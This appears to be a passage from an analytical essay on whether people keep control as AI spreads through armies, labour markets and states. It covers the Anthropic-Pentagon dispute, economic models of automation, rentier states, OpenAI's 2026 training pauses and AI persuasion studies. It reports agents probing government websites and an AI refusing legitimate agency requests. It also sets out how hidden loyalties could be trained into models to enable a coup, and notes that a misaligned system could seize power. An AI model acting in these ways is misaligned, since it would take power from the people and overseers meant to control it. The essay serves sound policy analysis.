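| | Anthropic | The Defense Department | Congress and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the decision | Can't read the department's prompts | Can review its own use, but not why the model answered as it did | Learn what the department chooses to declassify |
| Stop it | Can't shut the model down; could only enforce its contract | Can stop using Claude, but allowed 180 days to remove it | Can cut funds or change the law, usually after the event |
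| Change the rule | Must train a new model, which the department tests before accepting | Can change its instructions or its supplier, but depends on a supplier for a different model | Can legislate, if they know what to forbid |

Anthropic's "veto" was a promise in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and would have struggled to find out if somebody broke it. A department official made a more specific complaint, that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time, which would be impractical during a war.

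The order to drop Claude also tested, by accident, whether a government can stop using AI. The federal personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The military reportedly used Claude to start its operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the order. The military could give up the model, but not quickly, and Hegseth was counting on other AI companies to replace it. The episode is therefore good evidence that governments can change AI suppliers, but only weak evidence that they could return the work to people.

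### What leaving out armies costs the tool view

Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside as a field with its own dynamics. Sullivan accepts this distinction and argues that most of the checks they rely on are missing there. A hospital that adopts a bad AI tool risks lawsuits, and a firm that does so loses money. In war, taxpayers pay for failed projects and civilians suffer from errors, while secrecy hides both. The Pentagon accepts in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and threatens to review the funding of exercises that don't make enough use of AI.

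Sullivan draws the line between civilian and military use too sharply, because the incentives he describes in armies also exist in a welfare office. He suggests that governments are reluctant to let AI distribute benefits because they would bear the consequences of its mistakes. That may be true of the newest models, but the recipients bore the consequences of Robodebt's mistakes, and its managers ignored outside criticism for years without needing secrecy.

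Leaving out the armed forces would matter little if the tool view were only a forecast about productivity. But it is also a forecast that people will mostly stay in control, and that has to cover the armed forces, because whoever commands them can override decisions made everywhere else. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their optimism about accidents might not hold if competition over AI were unusually intense, or if the organisation using it were so powerful that its eventual failure would come too late to help anyone. Both conditions describe a large army fairly well. Slow adoption in hospitals and banks would do little to protect citizens whose government no longer needed soldiers' consent to use force against them.

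### Losing people who can refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the protesters and the troops' passive conduct. An automated force that did what its commander asked would have carried out the same orders without hesitating.

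Refusal by soldiers and officials is an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and his troops advanced into the city under a new commander. They and other units killed at least hundreds of people. Most officials who could have refused to run Robodebt ran it. Refusal seems to work best when an order is sudden, public and plainly wrong, and worst when the wrong is spread across a few thousand letters a week. Automating the work of obedient officials may therefore remove less protection than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but automating the troops outside a parliament could remove a great deal.

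Numbers matter too. If each of 100 officers independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one would refuse is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

If 100 copies of one AI model all respond alike, the chance that at least one refuses an order is the same as for a single copy, 5 per cent. Human officers influence one another, so the chance that at least one of them refuses is lower than if each decided independently. One refusal may achieve nothing, but a single officer can still warn a newspaper.

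Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as Tom Davidson and two co-authors recommend in *AI-enabled coups*. Such a system might be more dependable than a frightened conscript. A commenter on the same work raises a danger for anyone who tries to seize power with obedient AI. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and few people would be left to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself.

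Someone would have to decide which requests AI systems refuse, and the dispute over Claude suggests that this will be hard. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The worry has some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

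The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, not a firm that answers to its investors. This is a fair democratic objection to leaving the choice to Anthropic, but it offers no protection when the officials themselves give an illegal order. A legislature could write the required refusals into law and bind every supplier equally. It would then need inspectors with access to classified systems, since a government planning to misuse its army would have a strong reason to install a version of the AI without those refusals.

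## Whether people keep influence when their work is no longer needed

Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on implicit influence, so it matters whether people lose their say once nobody needs their work. No country has reached that point yet, so the closest evidence comes from pay and hiring, economic models of full automation, and states that depend on oil revenue.

### Labour's share of income

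If firms needed people less, the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, should fall. The United States publishes a quarterly figure for businesses outside farming, and a recent one is in the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series begins in 1947. (Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60 per cent comes from a different measure.)

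Most of the fall in the labour share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the New York Fed, puts the share at around 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and dates the long decline from the early 2000s. The drop since the pandemic was only 1.6 percentage points, and it followed much the same path as the drops after earlier recessions. Almost none of it came from activity moving into industries that employ few people; the share fell within industries. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because a lender that replaces its loan officers with AI also lowers the labour share within its own industry. But the economists saw nothing that needed a new explanation. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI with part of the recent rise in productivity but doesn't estimate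 how much.

Some of the decline in labor's share of income is an accounting effect. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other business owners who changed the legal form of their firms to save tax, so that earnings once counted as pay now count as profit. Zidar and Zwick think this explains about a third of the decline. Bernstein worries more about the rest, because before 2000 workers usually won back some of their share when unemployment was low, and this time they haven't.

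Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, disputes that shareholders are taking what workers lose. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent and after-tax profits by 113 per cent, but dividends and interest paid to individuals grew by only 52 per cent. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and Long approves because they can invest it. This is a fair correction about who has received the money so far, but it is less reassuring about influence, because a company's managers decide how to spend the profits it keeps.

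### Fewer openings for beginners

Employers still need nearly everybody who wants a job. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Researchers who find an effect of AI on employment mostly find it among people looking for their first job.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and firms have not dismissed more of them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call these facts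 descriptive because the gap shrinks when they account for education and because some of the trends began before generative AI.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. Large firms review their software contracts on fixed schedules, so some had a chance to adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Among firms that adopted it because of such a review, technical hiring was 29 per cent lower after a year, but total technical staff did not change measurably. A firm with 1,000 programmers that normally hires 30 a quarter would hire about nine fewer, which is under 1 per cent of its staff. Several quarters could pass before the difference showed in its total headcount.

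Studies of AI agents and of other countries have similar findings. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) estimates each public company's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moves with the use of agents. More exposed companies later advertised fewer jobs, with the drop concentrated below senior level. This finding depends on investors having judged the exposure correctly. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people fell more sharply in exposed occupations, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

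Other researchers doubt that AI is responsible. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Iscenko and Millet date the fall in job advertisements in exposed occupations to 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and suspect that rising interest rates caused it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap they found persists after controlling for exposure to interest rates. Studies of new graduates also differ. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in their unemployment in summer 2026, but a US Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates in the most exposed subjects had employment 5 points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower at the start of their careers. Both could be right, since only some graduates studied the exposed subjects, and those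 who take jobs outside their field, such as a programmer working in a café, don't count as unemployed.

Studies that find no effect of generative AI on employment are compatible with no displacement at all, but also with as much displacement as the time saved by AI would allow. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, start from surveys in which American workers report using AI for 4 to 6 per cent of their hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, total employment would be only about 2 per cent lower. In one of the comparisons they re-examined, that worst case corresponds to a loss of 0.36 for each unit of AI time, and the data can't exclude losses of up to 0.39.

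The hiring results matter for influence even if total employment holds up, because a graduate whom no lender hires has no work to withhold, while a loan officer with ten years' experience can still threaten to leave.

### What the models of full automation imply

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages if AI took over more human tasks each year, in order of complexity. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Meanwhile, firms build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. Wages can rise forever if there is a large enough supply of ever more complex tasks that AI has yet to reach. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines.

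Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) looks at the end of this process. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, which it can. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the rest, but nobody will pay them more than the value of the computing power that could replace them. A simplified version shows what this does to the labour share. Let C be the economy's computing power, H the computing power it would take to reproduce all human work, and A the output from each unit. Then

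output = A(C + H), total wages = AH, labour share = H / (C + H).

Workers receive half of all income when C equals H, 10 per cent when C is nine times H, and 1 per cent when C is 99 times H. Total wages stay at AH throughout, so workers' share of income can fall almost to zero without a pay cut.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask who would own such an economy. They argue that wealth has so far limited its own share of income, because machines need workers. The more machines there are, the scarcer and better paid the workers become. The standard formula makes this depend on σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers:

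capital income / labour income is proportional to (K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is capital and L is labour. Suppose labour starts with 60 per cent of income and capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, labour's share rises to 94 per cent. If σ is 2, it falls to 32 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push σ well above 1. They also expect the rich to save more and find better investments, so that ownership itself becomes more concentrated.

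These results come largely from the assumptions. All three models assume that AI can do nearly everything at a competitive price and that customers don't care who does the work. Some customers will care, as people still pay to watch human chess players whom a phone could beat. If land or energy runs short, its owners may collect much of the gain. Unger and Narayanan challenge an earlier step in the argument, because they regard total automation as only one of several directions in which people could develop AI. They think researchers favour it partly because of the culture of computer science. They may be right about the research, but a firm has a reason to replace an employee with AI if doing so costs less than the salary, whatever computer scientists prefer.

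The models predict what people would earn, but none of them includes a government that might stop responding to its citizens. Someone who earns little may still influence the government by voting.

### Richer with a smaller share

An invented economy makes the difference between income and influence easier to see. It produces 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. The poorer 90 per cent of people receive 70 per cent of the labour income and 30 per cent of the capital income, so their share of everything is

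0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent.

Automation then cuts labour's share to 20 per cent, and their share falls to

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38 per cent.

If output has tripled to 300 in the meantime, their income has still slightly more than doubled, from 54 to 114, while that of the richest tenth has risen from 46 to 186. An average person in that tenth used to receive about eight times as much as an average person in the rest of the population, and now receives about fifteen times as much. This is relative disempowerment, because most people can buy more, but the richest tenth's budget for any contest over land, newspapers or election campaigns has grown much faster than theirs.

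| The poorer 90 per cent | From work | From capital | From the state | Total | Share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 42 | 12 | 0 | 54 | 54% |
| After automation | 42 | 72 | 0 | 114 | 38% |
| After automation, if they own half the capital | 42 | 120 | 0 | 162 | 54% |
| After automation, with a tax of one third on capital income, paid out equally | 42 | 48 | 72 | 162 | 54% |

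Their income from work is 42 both before and after, so the whole gain comes from what they own, and a household with no savings gains nothing. If output had risen by less than 42 per cent, the poorer 90 per cent would have ended up with less than they started with.

Wider ownership or a tax can restore people's share of income, but neither makes employers need them again, as they did when more than three quarters of that income came from employers. With the tax, people receive 72 out of 162 from the state, and a later parliament can reduce that amount. If they own half the capital, the money doesn't depend on a yearly vote, but most would probably own it through funds whose managers cast the shareholder votes.

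### Taxing and sharing AI's income

Governments that rely on taxing work would have to find other revenue in any case. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share drops from 60 to 20 per cent, the maximum falls from 46 to 18 per cent of output. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming, and taxing AI capital directly if AI systems become large consumers.

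Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on the use of AI models. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and would add a percentage for the government, say ten cents on every dollar. The companies that rent out the computers would check the token count. The government of the country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

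They present this as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over employees. But they would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A lender's use of AI to decide loans is a business expense, so the firm could replace all forty officers without paying the tax. The proposal would raise money from people who use chatbots at home, but would do little to keep anyone in work.

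A state could also own part of the economy on its citizens' behalf. In the invented economy, a public fund that held a third of all capital and paid everyone an equal dividend would have the same effect as the tax. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget. Legislators have argued about its size ever since, and Alaskans haven't been able to keep the formula that used to set it. Trammell and Patel add that capital can move abroad, so a heavy tax on it would need many countries to act together.

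### States that live on oil

All these remedies assume that a government will keep paying people it doesn't need. There is some evidence that being needed matters. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016), and found that giving everyone the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich. Governments raised those taxes steeply when they conscripted millions of men for the world wars and voters felt that the rich should bear their part of the sacrifice. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though it concerns one policy in a few unusual decades.

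The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and religion. He found some support for three explanations. The first is that oil governments can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of them. The second is that these governments can afford large security forces. The third, which is the closest to what people fear from AI, is that oil makes a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs in which they would gain education and learn to organise.

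By contrast, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, worked against it. They argued that comparing oil states with other states mixes the effects of oil with those of other differences, such as a long history of weak government. So they followed individual countries over time, many from before they produced any oil, and estimated how each would have developed without it.

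Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then split Haber and Menaldo's data by period. Until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poor countries, and Andersen and Ross agreed that oil had done democracy no harm then. After governments nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves, dictatorships with oil became less likely to turn into democracies. A 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov pooled 29 studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal by region. The fairest reading is probably that oil helps existing dictators survive but seldom destroys an established democracy.

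Norway fits that reading. It had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund with published accounts. But the state still depends on its citizens' work, since most adults have jobs and pay high taxes. Norway therefore shows that a good government can stay good after a windfall, but not that it would stay good if its citizens' work lost its value.

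Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait fit relative disempowerment better. They receive generous services and secure public jobs, and they have little power to remove their rulers. However, migrants do most of the work in both countries and have less influence than the citizens. Their employers need workers but can easily replace any one of them, so being needed for work seems to give people influence only when they are hard to replace.

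A state funded by AI profits would differ from an oil state. Oil deposits can't be moved, but an AI company can move its profits and perhaps its data centres abroad, so the government might have to please the company's owners. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that it matters a great deal whether the state or private firms collect the money. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that oil can make democracy safer where inequality is high, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. AI profits would not have this effect if the rich owned the AI, because everyone else would want to tax their wealth.

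Oil states have also always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, so they show only what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers. If AI replaced these workers too, the effect could be much stronger than anything in the oil data. But most of the countries behind Ross's finding had weak institutions before the oil money arrived, and rich democracies would start from a better position.

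### A few people with loyal AI

The influence that most people lose may pass to others. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country, or to make its existing power permanent, because it would no longer need thousands of helpers who might refuse to take part or reveal the plan.

They describe three ways such a seizure could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government then buys. Because AI does a growing share of the work of training its successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on without many employees knowing. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.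 The three authors want developers to have outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and want no single person to control the strongest systems.

The plan could fail because rivals with comparable AI could resist, and because the plotters would need more obedient systems than OpenAI had at Hugging Face. Ordinary politics could also produce the same result more slowly, without a plot. In the invented economy, the richest tenth can already outspend everyone else combined. A government that depended on a handful of AI companies for its revenue would find it hard to refuse them.

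This scenario is awkward for the tool view. It meets the view's main condition, that AI does what its users want and people remain in charge of it, yet nearly everyone loses control of the state. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear concentrated power, but their forecast that people will mostly stay in control would be correct even if only a few dozen executives and generals held that control.

### Whether the owners would keep it

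Kulveit and colleagues think the debate focuses too much on small groups of people and too little on the chance that AI systems end up with the power themselves, as owners come to defer to them. Some systems might even effectively own themselves.

Competition among owners would speed this up. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes. One lets her AI invest freely and earns 10 per cent a year. The other insists on understanding each large decision, and the delays and mistakes reduce his return to 8 per cent. After fifty years, her fortune has grown 117-fold and his 47-fold, so his share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 29 per cent. Most of that wealth now belongs to the person who defers to her AI, even though nobody forced him to defer to his. Many people would still consider his a good choice, because he is much richer than he was and still makes his own decisions.

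The argument is weaker for a group that has already won power. A ruler with no serious rivals can accept losing two percentage points of growth, so the more concentrated power is, the less pressure there is to hand it to machines. Such a ruler would still have trouble knowing what was going on, because one person can look into very few of a country's decisions. A dictator today can ask a second general for another opinion, but AI advisers that are all copies of one model may give him the same answer each time.

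It matters less to most people whether Davidson is right that those at the top would notice and correct this, but it still matters. A human ruler grows old, quarrels with allies and may need to buy support, and subjects have sometimes won concessions at such moments. They would have fewer such chances if AI systems ran the country and the ruler only approved their decisions.

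## Whether people would notice and push back

Gradual disempowerment would take years, giving people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. write as if nobody would. Their accounts describe many loops in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička finds none in which a loss makes people angry and their reaction slows or reverses it.

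Jedlička is right that nobody in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario resists successfully, but the criticism is slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do write that societies develop "antibodies" to new technologies, as people slowly did to mass spam emails. However, they expect AI to change culture faster than people can learn, and they mention protest mainly to explain how a state with AI could prevent it.

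### What could slow or reverse the process

Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can have large effects even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, graduates who believe AI has reduced hiring can vote on that belief now, even though economists may argue for years about whether it is true.

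Jedlička expects AI to divide people into those whose living depends on the AI industry and those who mostly lose by it, and he expects each side to organise against the other. He thinks today's opponents of AI may be better placed than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, because many of them are skilled professionals.

Early choices can also be hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between rails. Writers on AI usually treat this lock-in as a danger, since a lender that has lost its loan officers can't easily go back to using them. But lock-in could also protect people if a law requiring human review came early enough for firms to build their procedures around it.

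Countries will make these choices differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls both its companies and what people may say about them. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. This is a good objection to the idea that every country would follow the same path, but it doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' point that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't.

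The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI systems that keep them company or help raise their children. Others will show reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened.

Jedlička's term "social singularity" describes what happens if people react to very advanced AI before it exists. Because they expect the technology, they might change laws and investment so much that it develops differently or never arrives.

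The paper doesn't estimate how strong any of these brakes would be, and Jedlička says it isn't a complete predictive model. People could resist and lose, so a future with plenty of conflict could still end in disempowerment. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever puts it down. In 1812 the British government sent thousands of troops against the machine-breakers, and Parliament made breaking textile frames punishable by death.

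### Resisting while it still works

Kulveit and colleagues object that relying on income payments leaves people more dependent on the state. The same objection applies to other remedies. If the state protects its citizens from manipulative AI media, officials decide what people may read and hear, which makes it harder to organise against those officials. If citizens instead get more power over the state, whoever uses AI to shape their opinions also gains power over it.

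This shows that a remedy can do damage elsewhere, but not that the damage outweighs the benefit. Many democracies have regulated broadcasting for decades, and their citizens still vote governments out of office.

The timing of resistance may matter more. Let x be the share of a country's work that AI has taken over. Few people have a grievance when x is small, and few have any work to withhold when x is close to 1. Suppose the pressure they can exert depends on both, and that they also have some influence v, such as their votes, that doesn't depend on their work:

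pressure = x(1 − x + v).

If v is zero, pressure is greatest when AI does half the work and falls to zero when it does everything. If v is 0.5, pressure peaks at 0.56, when AI does three quarters of the work, and is still 0.50 under full automation. The formula is only an illustration, but it isolates a disagreement about whether v depends on x. If votes and courts work regardless of people's economic importance, a late reaction can still succeed. If v shrinks as x grows, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people have to act while employers and governments still need them.

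American film and television writers acted early. In 2023 they went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. This is the kind of reaction Jedlička has in mind, and the resulting rule addresses gradual automation rather than a dramatic accident. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the studios still needed the writers' scripts.

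### The Flash Crash

In the stock market, people had to regain control after computers had taken over most of the trading. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US market regulators that September, the program kept its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

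The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Shares in a few large companies briefly traded for a cent.

Another program, run by the futures exchange, halted the fall in that market. It detected that further sales might cause a steep drop and stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Price limits later replaced this rule. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite these circuit breakers as an example of how society can regulate a new use of automation when the need arises.

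The response to the 2010 flash crash is a fair example of people regaining control, though they took back very few decisions. The exchanges cancelled about 20,000 of the day's most absurd trades, but computers went on choosing what to buy and sell. People limited those choices by writing a rule for when trading has to stop, and a computer applies it because no person could react in time.

The regulators found it much harder to see what the computers were doing. They needed almost five months to explain an event that had lasted about half an hour. In 2012 they ordered the industry to build a single record of all share orders, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020. The trading pauses also caused problems. Nearly 1,300 pauses on one day in August 2015 made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares.

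A crash is also unusually easy to notice, because everyone can watch the price. The losers include rich investors with good lawyers, and a five-second pause does almost no harm. The lending firm's wrongful refusals would produce no such signal to trigger a circuit breaker.

### How OpenAI reacted in 2026

People could also react to the attack on Hugging Face, which was just as visible. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

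The pause only delayed things, but OpenAI also changed an internal rule. If its monitors now detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert three teams of staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff who are unsure should therefore stop the work, whereas an officer who has doubts at the lending firm's approval step only falls behind. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it covers. However, the monitors are themselves AI systems, and OpenAI's plan for regaining control includes handing security work to AI too. The company wrote, "We expect models to soon drive most security work".

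It is hard to say how much outside pressure contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. By September, the pressure was more obvious. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussing a voluntary pause shared with rival companies, after resignations and widely read warnings from former researchers. At the same time, despite public alarm about AI, existing customers were using so much computing power that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

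OpenAI paused training again late that month, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again in future. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". In October the company said it had resumed training, now without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

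These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and they are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, what would count as safe enough, and when to start again. It has since proposed giving up some of this control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their call leaves a very large decision with AI companies unless it leads to a binding limit.

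### What governments and the public did

The US government has already taken one such decision from a company. On June 12, before the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses new models in practice, although the president's order on testing them disclaims any licensing requirement. The withdrawal was brief, but it showed that officials could overrule the company on when to release a model. Ordinary citizens gained little from this, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

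California's lawsuit against OpenAI could have a more lasting effect. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If the state wins, courts will help determine what precautions AI companies must take, which is close to the liability that Kapoor and Narayanan asked for in September. So far, neither the suit nor the Federal Trade Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have changed who decides. The commission has demanded documents and testimony and may learn much about how the companies make decisions, but it hasn't yet ordered them to change any.

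Six companies have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could let outsiders see more of what the companies do, but probably could not stop a training run against a company's wishes, because the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors.

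The public was uneasy about AI well before these events. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only one in ten were more excited than concerned. Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety campaigners with keeping up pressure on companies after this summer's incidents.

All this is good evidence for Jedlička. Within five months of the break-in, a company had stopped its own training twice, a state had sued it, and federal officials were questioning its industry. But most of these reactions followed a security breach or the fear of one, where people could identify a victim, a date and a culprit. There is no such event when a lender's officers gradually stop reading files, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that the public would react to thousands of firms doing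 the same.

### Whether AI could talk people out of resisting

People might also lose the will to resist if AI is good enough at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders so far. The study, led by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, includes four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

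| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had weeks of notice, paid research time, and cash prizes. Some returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and they still lost. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and only about 12 under these limits. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

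In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside such studies, few people spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds.

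Covert persuasion is much harder for a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

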